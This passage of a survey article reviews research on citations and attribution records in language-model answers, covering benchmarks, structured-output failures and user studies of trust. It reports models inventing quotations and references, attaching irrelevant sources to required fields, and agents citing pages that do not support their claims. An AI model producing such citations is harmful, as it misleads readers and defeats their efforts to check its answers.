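| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 52.1 |

Every model's average score fell. GPT-4o lost the most, dropping more than 15 points on summaries of government reports and on a small set of real user queries. The effect varied by task. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, gained six points on questions that required combining facts from several documents. Zhang, Bai and colleagues attribute the declines to the models' training, which included few answers in this form.

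They also tried adding citations to GLM-4's finished answers. This left the answers unchanged and gave a citation F1 of 65.8, about the same as the 65.4 GLM-4 got when it cited while writing. The highest citation score, 79.1, came from a version in which GLM-4 saw only about 40 retrieved sentences instead of the whole document, but that version's answers scored only 79% as high on correctness as GLM-4's uncited answers. Giving a model less to read can therefore improve its citation score while making its answers worse.

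Those seven models are all old, and the strongest evidence that citing can improve answers comes from newer ones. Banerjee and colleagues asked models for either a bare answer or a JSON object with the supporting line numbers and the answer. In one test, they hid one fact in a book of up to a million characters and asked a question that sometimes required an inference from it. In books of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 points when they had to give line numbers. Among the open-weight models, GLM-5.2 gained up to 16 points, and GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing.

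Accuracy was no different with line numbers on an easier test, where the frontier models were already right nearly every time. On a more realistic test of 50 questions about news articles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 68% correctly without line numbers and 82% with them.

The order of the fields may explain these gains. The JSON example puts the line numbers first, so the model has to locate the evidence before it answers. The other prompt asked for the answer alone, with no explanation, which left the model no room to write out its reasoning. Citing lines may have served as a short reasoning step, and asking the model to think first might have helped as much. The citation prompt also allowed the model to reply "NA" and told it to use only the context, while the other prompt allowed strong logical inferences. The samples were small, with 16 placements of the hidden fact per book length and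 two questions per placement, so a gain of 19 points is about six more right answers.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of requesting evidence from the effect of specifying a format. It reports how Gemini 3.1 Pro did on 2,160 reasoning tasks with its original prompt, with a request for explicit JSON, and with a request for JSON plus evidence. The paper's FC score was 50.8% with the original prompt, and it rose by 45.0 points with the JSON request and by 46.2 points with the request for JSON plus evidence. For this model and these tasks, nearly all of the improvement came from spelling out the output format, and asking for evidence as well added about one point. Parsing can't explain the gain, because all but one of the 6,480 responses parsed. The evidence was valid in 96.3% of the responses that required it.

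Asking for citations can also make a model more likely to report that information is missing. In *Cite Before You Speak*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an Amazon shopping assistant with two carefully written prompts, only one of which asked for citations. On real customer conversations, the retrieved product information supported 95.5% of claims with the citation prompt, compared with 83.9% with the other. On 60 questions for which retrieval had found nothing relevant, every response with the citation prompt said that the information was missing, while only 37% of responses with the other prompt were fully consistent with the product facts.

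This measures caution more than correctness, because an assistant could raise its share of supported claims by saying less. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many useful answers their assistant lost. Only about half of the sentences had a citation, and only about 71% of the citations supported their sentence. So the request seems to have changed what the model claimed even where it didn't produce a good citation. When the team added the instructions to the assistant's shared prompt, its other functions got worse and it put citations where they didn't belong.

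Asking for citations did more harm with video, lowering Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy by 17 points on the questions that Yan and colleagues used.

Onweller and colleagues report a related pattern in deep research agents, where the providers whose models cited most had lower rates of support for the cited facts. OpenAI's models produced the most citations, and their cited pages supported 39% to 59% of the facts, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model drawing on more passages is more likely to mix them up. But the study compared different companies' models and didn't ask any one model to cite more or less, so it is weak evidence about the effect of requesting citations.

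### Training on cited answers

Training a model to cite might remove the cost, if the cost comes from unfamiliarity. Two experiments disagree.

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on a synthetic set of cited answers and compared it with a version trained without the citations. The answers from the model trained with citations were less correct. The researchers think a citation number has no meaning by itself, so producing one pulls the model's attention away from the content and breaks the connection between one sentence and the next.

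Their remedy is to give the number a meaning. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. C2-Cite replaces the embedding of each citation marker with the average of the embeddings in the document it refers to:

c_i = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_N) / N

where e_1 to e_N are the embeddings of the N tokens in document i. The model also learns to predict where a citation belongs and which document it should name, and to pay more attention to recent markers as it writes.

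On ASQA, C2-Cite raised citation F1 from 47.1 to 75.3 and correctness from 41.2 to 48.8, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The correctness score counts how many of the expected short answers appear in the response, which suits ASQA better than ROUGE-L does. Without the new embeddings, correctness fell to 40.9, so they seem to be responsible for the improvement. On QAMPARI, whose questions have many right answers, C2-Cite scored lower on correctness than ordinary fine-tuning (13.8 against 16.0). The method therefore reduces the conflict between citing and answering on some tasks but doesn't remove it.

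The *LongCite* experiment had the opposite result. Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on about 45,000 long documents with questions and cited answers, and separately trained the same base models on the same data with the citations removed. The models trained with citations scored higher, at 71.7 versus 67.6 in one pair and 70.4 versus 65.6 in the other. The researchers read the answers and found that the citing models invented less and drew on the whole document, while the others relied too much on its opening. They suggest that citing sentence numbers helps the model keep track of which parts it has covered.

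That explanation would also account for some of the disagreement. Keeping track of coverage is useful in a document of tens of thousands of words, but hardly matters with the five short passages per question that Yu and colleagues used. The training data may matter too. In *LongCite*, a model wrote each answer before adding the citations, so the citations couldn't have made the answers in the training data worse. Neither experiment used a model larger than 9 billion parameters, and the developers of larger commercial models don't publish comparisons of this kind.

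### A cleaner experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of an attribution object on the answer. An experiment that did would put the same questions and documents to the same model in four ways:

| Condition | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|
| Free text, no citations | – |
| Free text, citations requested | The model has to find and mark its evidence |
| Attribution objects requested | It has to divide the answer into claims and fill in fields |
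| Attribution objects enforced | The decoder blocks tokens that break the schema |

All four conditions should otherwise be the same. Each should use numbered lines and give the same instructions about length, using only the documents and what to do when they don't contain the answer. Each should also allow the same chance to reason first and the same number of retries. A fifth condition, with JSON claims but no evidence fields, would show whether any loss in the third row came from the JSON or from the evidence fields. Running the object conditions once with the quotation before the claim and once with it after would test whether the gains Banerjee and colleagues found depend on the order.

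Answers should be scored against a list of facts that a good answer must contain, such as the date when the library reopens and the condition that the roof must pass inspection. Software should first remove the citations and turn the objects back into prose, so that the judge comparing each answer with the list can't tell which condition produced it. Refusals should be counted separately, split by whether the documents contained the answer. That split would have made the ASQA result much easier to interpret.

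The experiment would also need more questions than most of these studies used. If exactly one of two conditions is correct on 15% of the questions, and their true difference in accuracy is 3 points, an ordinary significance test would need about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. FullCite's result for BioASQ's factual questions comes from 175 questions, and the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on news articles comes from 50.

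## How attribution formats fail

An error in an attribution record does little harm if software rejects the record before anyone reads it. The worst errors pass every check that is easy to run. The table shows the library example with one change at a time and gives the simplest check that would detect each change.

| Change to the library records | What would notice |
|---|---|
| The output stops halfway through the second record | A parser |
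| The first record has no `quote` field | A parser that also checks the schema |
| The first record's source is `website` | A lookup in the documents |
| Its quotation is "closes for six months on 3 March" | A lookup |
| Its quotation is exact but its character positions are wrong | A lookup |
| It cites the budget's line about 220,000 euros instead | A comparison of meaning |
| One record contains the first two claims but quotes only the notice | A comparison of meaning |
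| The claim about borrowed books cites the notice because the field was required | A comparison of meaning |
| The answer gives the closing date, but no record covers it | A completeness check |
| An answer needs both documents, but its record names one | A completeness check |

### Broken, truncated and rejected output

Syntax errors are now uncommon with short schemas. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema. GPT-5.4's output parsed and matched the schema 99.3% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash's did so 93.9% of the time.

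Long outputs fail far more often. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on filling in schemas from 35 PDFs, and only 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid output. Of the 103 failures, 41 contained nothing parseable, 31 had a comma after the last field, and 9 stopped before the end. The other 22 involved documents too long for the service to accept.

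Whether the output was valid depended more on its own length than on the length of the document. Loan agreements averaged 137 pages but needed only about 900 tokens of JSON, and every attempt that the services accepted was valid. The schema for research papers had 16 fields, but one was a list of references that could exceed 100 entries. Those outputs needed about 25,000 tokens, and 39% were valid. Attribution records resemble the reference lists because the same few fields repeat for every claim. Output covering twenty claims should be valid, but output for a research report with several hundred might not be.

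Software can delete a stray comma without changing the content. Closing the brackets on a truncated answer is riskier, because the output then parses, which hides the missing claims. Retrying helps with random errors, but an answer that was too long the first time will probably be too long again. Retries can also end in refusal, as they often did in FullCite, and they make failures harder to measure. For models without guaranteed schemas, *ClaimDB* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, reruns any response that breaks the schema. That is fair in a test of reasoning, but the scores don't show developers how many calls each answer took.

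When Ferguson and colleagues turned on the providers' own schema enforcement, a form of constrained decoding that should prevent syntax errors, valid outputs fell from 107 to 77. Most of the drop came from the résumé schema. Models had produced 26 valid outputs when it was only part of the prompt, but all three providers rejected it as a constraint. Enforcement helped OpenAI's models with the long reference lists. GPT-5.2's share of correct fields on research papers rose from 6% to 51%, while both Claude models' shares fell to zero.

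Providers reject schemas because a decoding engine has to translate every rule in the schema into a mask, and each engine supports only part of the schema language. *JSONSchemaBench* measures this on nearly 10,000 real schemas. It distinguishes declared coverage, the share of schemas an engine accepts, from empirical coverage, the share for which the output then turns out valid. Dividing the second by the first gives the compliance rate, which shows how far a developer can trust an engine that has accepted a schema. These are the results for schemas with 100 to 500 fields:

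| Engine | Accepted | Valid output | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| Llamacpp | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 9% | 100% |
| No enforcement | 100% | 13% | 13% |

OpenAI used its own model and the others used a small Llama model, so only the overall pattern of results can be compared. OpenAI accepted few of these schemas, but its output followed the ones it accepted. All the engines did much better on simple function calls, which are closer in size to an attribution record. Even there, a single rule can cause long delays. Outlines often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process rules such as a closed list of values, which the `source` field relies on.

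An engine can also accept a schema but enforce it wrongly. An under-constrained engine lets invalid output through, for instance by ignoring a 20-character minimum for quotations. An over-constrained engine blocks valid output, which may be what happened in the calendar test. On an official test suite with 45 categories of rules, XGrammar failed to compile a schema in 3 categories and let invalid output through in 38. Guidance failed to compile a schema in 25 categories and let invalid output through in 1. Developers should therefore validate the output even when an engine accepts the schema.

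These engines have changed since early 2025, but they still reject some schemas. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 2,761 prompts with schemas that people had written for web pages. The test produced 245 genuine rejections, mostly because a schema was too large or used an unsupported rule about extra fields. At most three came from GPT-5.6, so Claude rejected about 9% of the schemas. An earlier report of the same run gave a rejection rate of 62% because it included calls that had hit a rate limit.

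The test script retried each rejected call in plain JSON mode. Many production systems would sensibly do the same, but the retried answer isn't guaranteed to follow the schema and looks just like the others, so the software should record which mode produced it.

### Invented sources and inexact quotations

Models given a set of documents rarely cite one that doesn't exist. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) asked six models 67 veterinary questions and required an excerpt, a source identifier and line numbers after each claim. At most 2% of the citations named a nonexistent source. The models were much less reliable at quoting exactly, with the share of exact excerpts ranging from 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42% for Mistral Small 4.

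Most inexact quotations are reformatted or paraphrased source text rather than inventions. Among 100 unmatched excerpts that Kartáč and colleagues used to test a classifier, 37 differed from the source only in formatting, 44 were paraphrases and 19 were hallucinations. The failure rate therefore depends on how strict the matching is. In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, claude-haiku-4.5 copied 44.8% of its quotations character for character, but 69.0% passed when the check allowed for differences in case, symbols and ellipses.

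Lookups also raise false alarms when software converts the source badly. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), a program failed to find 7.74% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's evidence in the converted PDFs. The rate fell to 1.44% when the program ignored evidence from tables and figures. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reports the largest correction. Its first version put the rate of phantom references in survey papers about language models at 17%, but a second audit, using reference lists from the papers' source files, found about 0.14%.

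A loose lookup can make the opposite mistake and accept an invented quotation. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a system for judging how new a paper's ideas are, compares two texts by dividing twice the number of tokens they share by their combined length in tokens. The invented quotation "closes for six months on 3 March" and the real one are each seven words long and share five words, so their ratio is 10/14, or 0.71, which would pass a threshold of 0.6. FullCite's word-overlap measure scores the same pair at 5/9, or 0.56, which is below its threshold.

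The program has to search for each quotation in the document that the record names, not just check each field separately. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes how models citing papers from memory combine real surnames, a real journal and a plausible title into a publication that doesn't exist. The same can happen on a small scale with supplied documents. If a record names the notice but quotes the budget, both the source and the quotation are real, so checking them separately won't catch the error.

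When a lookup fails, software can either flag the quotation or repair it. *OpenNovelty* marks the quotation as not found and automatically weakens any judgment that relied on it. A formatting difference could therefore undermine a sound judgment, but the error stays visible. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), a study of criminal court opinions, uses software that finds the passage that the quotation was meant to reproduce and replaces the model's version with the exact text. This stops invented wording from reaching later steps, but it removes the evidence that the model had misread the passage. Keeping the original quotation next to the repaired one would preserve that evidence with almost no extra effort.

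### Wrong positions and table cells

The phrase "closes for roof repairs on 3 March" runs from character 22 to character 56 of the notice. If a model gives both positions three characters too low, the reader sees "ry closes for roof repairs on 3 Ma". Small errors like this are typical. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), models had to find names in a text and give their positions. When the name was right but the position was wrong, the position was off by at most three characters in 81% to 90% of cases.

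Software can avoid the problem by searching for the quoted words, unless they occur more than once, as "roof" does in the notice. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding a field that identifies the intended occurrence, but the model then has to count again. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) proposes having the model copy the whole text and tag the relevant words. A mask keeps the copy exact, and software works out the positions from the tags. The output is longer than the document, which rules the method out for a long report.

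Table cells are harder to cite than sentences. In *VITAB-A*, Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models a table, a question and the correct answer, and asked for the coordinates of the supporting cells, such as B3. They supplied the tables as images, Markdown text or JSON. Because JSON was a format for the source, the results don't measure how well models write attributions in JSON. The results table averages four models with about 4 billion parameters over three prompt styles. Its last column comes from a separate test in which the models had to answer the questions themselves.

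| Table supplied as | Cells cited correctly | Rows | Columns | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 33.9% | 61.0% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| Markdown | 25.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% | 55.1% |
| JSON | 0.9% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 55.2% |

The models found the right row more often than the right column in images and Markdown, but not in JSON. They could clearly read the JSON, since they answered questions from it as well as from Markdown. Alqurnawi and colleagues suggest that JSON lacks the visual layout that helps a model locate a cell. That may be right, but every model scored below 2% with every prompt, which could also mean that the models and the answer key numbered the rows differently. Counting the citations that missed by exactly one row would test this explanation.

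If a record contains only a cell's coordinates, a lookup can't detect that they point to the wrong cell, because the wrong cell exists too. If the record also includes the cell's value, software can compare it with the value at those coordinates and will miss the error only when the wrong cell has the same value.

### Real passages that don't support the claim

Many records that pass a lookup are still wrong. Kartáč and colleagues removed every excerpt that they couldn't match to its source, then had veterinary practitioners, recent graduates and students judge 4,068 claims. The remaining excerpts failed to support almost half of the claims. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a similar problem with court decisions. After a filter removed invented citations, annotators found that about a fifth of the model's stated reasons for a citation didn't match how the judge had used it.

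Claims often contain information that is missing from the quotation. Zhang and colleagues classified 401 cases in which a quotation given by claude-opus-5 did not fully support the claim, and in 347 of them the claim had added information. In one, the claim recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation mentioned the aspirin and not the week.

Packing several claims into one record makes this more likely. The obvious remedy is to split them, but a claim such as "It closes on 3 March" may then no longer show what "it" refers to, so Kartáč and colleagues give the splitting model up to 2,000 characters of the preceding text. Splitting also adds records, which lengthens the output and brings back the risk of truncation.

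A model may also fill in a source only because the field is required, much as some models copied the example time span from their prompt. Allowing `null` lets the model report that it has no source, but also makes it easy to skip a search that would have succeeded. Software can send records with no source for a second search, but it shouldn't reject them and ask the model to try again, because the model would then be most likely to pass by attaching an irrelevant source.

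Another model can compare the claim with the passage, but it will miss many errors when the passage is on the right topic. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests this by replacing the cited page in legal citations with another page from the same case. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the swaps and wrongly flagged 4.1% of the good citations, while GPT-4o caught 60.6% and wrongly flagged 34.9%. With extra grounding in the sources, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 51.5% of the swaps and GPT-4o caught 77.5%, but their false alarm rates rose to 5.1% and 49.3%. In the library example, the equivalent error would be to cite the first line of the notice for the reopening date. A careless checker might accept that citation because both lines are about the closure.

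Since neither people nor models can check everything well, it makes sense to start with the claims that could do most damage. Kartáč and colleagues rate each claim's potential for harm, w, from 1 to 5, and calculate:

score = (sum of w^2.426 over the supported claims) / (sum of w^2.426 over all claims)

The exponent is set so that, if all five ratings were equally common, claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight. Suppose a passage gives a drug dose (rated 5) and the number of dogs in a study (rated 2). The score is 0.10 if only the dose lacks support and 0.90 if only the number of dogs does. The strongest judging models found at least 80% of the high-risk passages this way, with a fair number of false alarms. Some weaker open models were too lenient to be much use, since they rejected only about 20% of the claims, while the experts rejected almost half.

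### Missing records and missing second sources

The checks so far cover only existing records, so software has to compare the records with the answer to find claims that have none. In Zhang and colleagues' study, citations covered only 49.6% of gpt-4.1-mini's claims, 66.1% of glm-4.7-flash's and 74.8% of claude-haiku-4.5's, compared with at least 92% for the other eleven models. gpt-4.1-mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, and claude-haiku-4.5 sometimes added an uncited summary.

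A developer can rule this out by building the visible answer entirely from the records, but the prose will be choppy. Otherwise another model has to list the claims in the answer, and it may miss some. When Zhang and colleagues used this second method, their filter counted only 345 of the 792 sentences from claude-haiku-4.5 as claims, partly because claude-haiku-4.5 had written quotations into its prose.

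A missing second source is harder to notice. Suppose a reserve fund is paying for a building's roof, and someone asks when that building will close. The model replies that the Riverside library closes on 3 March and quotes only the closure notice. The quotation fully supports that claim, but only the budget shows that the reserve fund is paying for the library's roof.

*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes response failures, where the answer itself is wrong and so no citation could support it, from citation failures, where the answer is good but the cited evidence is incomplete. Counting the two together makes models look worse at citing than they are. On one set of questions, Qwen3-32B cited 62.5% of the necessary documents overall, but 76.1% when it had answered correctly.

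The study tested 18 models on four sets of questions, with about 20 documents per question. The models cited sources with bracketed numbers, so the results cover how they chose sources, not how they handle JSON. The table gives the average percentage of the necessary documents that a model cited when its answer was correct.

| Model | One document states the answer | One document, yes/no answer | Chain of two to four documents | Two news articles |
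|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.6 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |

All but the smallest models could cite a single document almost perfectly, even for a yes/no answer whose wording appears nowhere in the source. They had trouble when the answer depended on several documents. GPT-5.2 answered about 1,660 of the chained questions correctly, but 504 of those answers (30%) had incomplete evidence. These answers had one citation too few on average, and 89% of the citations they did include were right. Models usually cited the document that contained the answer's own words and left out the documents for earlier steps in the chain.

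As a remedy, Buchmann and Gurevych propose Citention, which scores every document in three ways and combines the results. In simplified form, the score for document d is:

score(d) = w₁G(d) + w₂A(d) + w₃R(d) + b

G is the probability the model gave to its citation of the document, or zero if it didn't cite the document. A is how much the model attended to the document while writing the answer. R comes from an ordinary search using the question and the answer. The weights and the constant b come from training examples, and the system cites the documents with the highest scores. On the chained questions, this scoring raised the share of necessary documents cited from 68.0% to 83.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 54.3% to 80.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Search helped most with the early steps in the chain, probably because it also used the question.

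Citention needs the model's attention weights, so it won't work with closed models. The test also made the task easier than it would be in use by fixing the number of documents Citention picked at one more than the question needed. Citention therefore couldn't stop too early, the most common failure, while a model citing on its own could. A developer doesn't know how many sources an answer needs, and would have to choose between leaving some out and making the reader look through irrelevant ones.

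## Do attributions make an answer easier to check?

A reader who doubts a date in an answer has to find the source passage, read it and decide whether it supports the date. An attribution makes the passage quicker to find, but it can also lead the reader to assume that checking is unnecessary.

### How much text is left to read

Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, describe a system for readers who want to check one detail instead of a whole sentence. The reader highlights some words in an answer, and the system looks for the source text that supports them:

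1. A language model rewrites the highlighted words so that they stand alone. If the reader highlights "it reopens on 14 April", the model replaces "it" with "the Riverside library".
2. A model reads the sources and copies out the supporting passages.
3. Software searches the sources for those passages, allowing small differences, and asks the model again up to five times if it finds no match. If every attempt fails, the system falls back on the answer's original citation, or on all the documents if there wasn't one.

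The main test simulated highlighting without human readers. GPT-4o split each answer into single facts, and software matched each fact to words in the answer. The table shows how much text a reader would have to read to check each fact, excluding common words such as "the", and how often an automatic judge found that the text supported the fact. The figures before the arrows are the results without LAQuer.

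| Task and original attribution | Words to read | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, whole documents | 1,682 → 32 | 84.5% → 49.7% |
| Summaries, passages for each sentence | 33 → 15 | 58.0% → 42.4% |
| Long answers, whole documents | 4,637 → 38 | 71.0% → 65.4% |
| Long answers, passages for each sentence | 43 → 17 | 83.9% → 69.6% |

For long answers, LAQuer cut the text to read by 99% compared with citing whole documents, while support fell by about six points. Support fell much further for summaries. In 20 examples that the researchers judged themselves, it dropped from 91.5% with whole documents to 39.0% with LAQuer, often because the selected text left out context. In one case, the text covered the issues raised about a Supreme Court nominee but didn't mention the Supreme Court. Readers can fill in that context when the passage is highlighted in its document, but not from the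 snippet alone.

Hirsch and colleagues also used attributions made by people to estimate how much a reader must read when every attributed passage is right. Checking a sentence against whole documents requires reading about 7,227 characters on average, compared with 231 for checking it against the exact passages. Checking a single fact against its exact passages requires 128. They report that checking facts instead of sentences saves 54%, but they compare 128 with 279, their figure for a fact supported by full source sentences. Compared with the 231 characters for a sentence and its exact passages, the saving is 45%. Pointing to the exact passages removes about 7,000 characters of reading, and dividing the sentence into facts removes only about 100 more.

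### Faster checks, but not always better ones

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on whether such links help people. In its method, SymGen, a model writes the name of a table field wherever a value belongs, and software then fills in the value. Readers can hover over a number in the finished text to see which cell it came from.

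Sixty people each checked four summaries of basketball games against a table of statistics, two with these links and two without. The researchers had put an error in some summaries by swapping one field for another whose value differed by at most two. With the links, people took 20% less time on average but were no better at spotting errors. They also felt 5% more confident in their verdicts.

The way the researchers introduced the errors may explain why accuracy didn't improve. A wrong number still linked to a real cell containing that number, so the reader had to notice that the cell belonged to the wrong player or the wrong statistic. Readers face the same problem when a quotation is verbatim but doesn't support its claim.

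*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to help people check a model's answers. The answers were facts supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% were wrong. One group of participants had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's words, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

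People were faster with the paragraphs than with the whole article, and about as accurate, though there was some evidence that the whole article was safer for complex answers, where three paragraphs may leave out something important. People were also faster with the explanations, but they accepted more wrong answers. An attribution object with a field for a written justification could therefore mislead readers more than one with only a quotation. However, the model had been prompted to justify every answer, including the false ones, so explanations from a more neutral prompt might have misled people less.

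The most encouraging results come from *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), which examines claims about how people move through a website, such as "31.30% of users abandon their sessions". A reader who wonders which users these are can hover over the number to see that the system selected mobile visitors from South Africa, found that 67.3% put something in their cart and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

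Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each, dividing them among answers with these citations, answers with program code and answers with no explanation. In one experiment every claim was correct, and people rated the claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In the other, some claims were wrong, and people rated the wrong ones as less accurate with citations than with either code or no explanation. This suggests that citations don't simply make every claim look more accurate. Law and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, in which clickable web sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones.

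Each of SymGen's basketball links identifies one cell, while Law and colleagues' panel for the website citations shows every step behind the number, so readers can see a wrong filter or subtraction. That may be why only the panel helped people recognise errors, although the tasks and measures also differed.

More scepticism doesn't always change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that sets out claims and evidence for answers about research papers. The interface lowered people's trust in the model, with a medium effect size of 0.44, but there was no significant change in how much they relied on the model's output when writing. With only 26 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest change. The paper suggests that people may have been too busy learning the interface to edit much.

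### Trust from citations that nobody opens

Most of these experiments required participants to check the answers, but *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) made checking optional. Its 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, which were search results for the answer for some participants and random links from earlier participants' questions for others.

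Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). Checking meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address.

The evidence that even random citations raised trust is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In the regression, having citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 that could be due to chance. The regression also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes every effect look more certain than it is.

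The 0.27-point penalty for random citations is puzzling because participants could not tell a random citation from a relevant one without hovering over it, and they did so on only about 10% of cited answers. On the rest, a random citation should have raised trust as much as a relevant one. If the checked answers caused the whole penalty, they must have lost nearly three points each. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only slightly below answers with no citations. Much of the penalty probably reflects differences between the groups of participants.

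A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects, including gun control and vaccines. References raised both trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and it made no difference whether the references were valid. But the "invalid" version replaced only one reference with a broken, irrelevant or invented one, and only in seven of the nine answers. Google's original references for the other two already included invented ones. The experiment therefore shows that people don't notice one bad reference among several, which is a more realistic danger than an answer whose references are all bad. The effect varied by subject and was statistically significant for only three of the nine.

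The references encouraged some checking. People who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw the same AI answers without them. Li and Aral also found that people with greater trust in the answers clicked more but spent less time evaluating them.

Attributions make answers faster to check but also make readers trust them more, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the reader. A reviewer who must check every claim in a contract summary benefits fully from the faster checking, and the extra trust matters less because they check the claims anyway. Someone casually asking about a vaccine probably won't open the source, so the citation mostly makes the answer more believable. That is harmless when the citation is good, but a reader who hasn't opened the source can't tell whether it is.

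### Why a quick look isn't enough

Even readers who open a link may only notice whether the page loads and covers the right subject. The study of deep research agents by Onweller and colleagues shows that these checks reveal little about whether the page supports the claim. They scored whether each link worked, whether the cited page was relevant, and whether it supported the claim. The table shows five of the 14 models they tested on questions drawn from a set of 130.

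| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4's links nearly always led to a working page on the right subject, but the page supported the claim less than half the time. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which claude-sonnet-5 claimed that minerals near the Earth's core cause unusual seismic readings there, but cited a source that attributes the readings to temperature. The topic and even the numbers matched, so a reader would notice the error only by following the source's argument.

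More searching made the cited pages less likely to support the facts. Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls (uses of a tool such as web search) two models could make. This table shows how often the cited pages supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

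Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout. This fits the researchers' suggestion that models mix up passages when they draw on more of them. The scoring may also contribute. The parser assigns each citation to the uncited sentences before it as well, so in longer passages with fewer citations, more sentences would be checked against a page that the model never meant to cite for them. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about, and the researchers calibrated it on only 50 to 100 of its verdicts. These problems could change the exact percentages, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between relevance and support.

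### Letting a program judge support

Software can test links without a model. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links cited by ten models and agents. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and probably never existed.

Judging whether the cited passages support a statement is harder. The usual method is the entailment test described earlier as a training reward. A statement scores 1 if its cited passages together imply it and 0 if they don't.

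Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that this verdict is too coarse and that the judge is given too little information. The test gives no credit for a passage that supports most of a statement, even when no better passage exists. It also gives full marks to any passage that implies the statement, even when a more reliable one was available. In their example, a model cites a science-fiction film script instead of a physics book for the concept of inertia. The test also penalises sentences that need no citation, such as one that repeats the question or draws a conclusion from earlier sentences. In their data, 13% of statements didn't come from the retrieved documents.

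Their alternative gives the judge more to read and more ratings to choose from:

rating = f(cited passages; all retrieved passages, whole answer, question), from 1 to 5

Human annotators first decided whether each statement came from the retrieved documents, the question, earlier parts of the answer or the model's own knowledge. For statements from the documents, they marked which citations to delete or add and why, then rated the citations as a whole. Three people annotated each answer, and their agreement on the ratings was 0.774, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

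Suppose the answer in the library example states that the library reopens on 14 April, but quotes the line that makes this depend on the roof inspection. The entailment test should give this citation a zero, the same score as a citation to the budget. A five-point rating can show that the answer cites the right passage but the claim needs correcting.

Xu and colleagues then had GPT-4o follow a similar procedure and compared its ratings with the human ratings on 1,000 answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly.

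| Automatic measure | Correlation for statements | Correlation for whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment test, recall | 0.409 | 0.223 |
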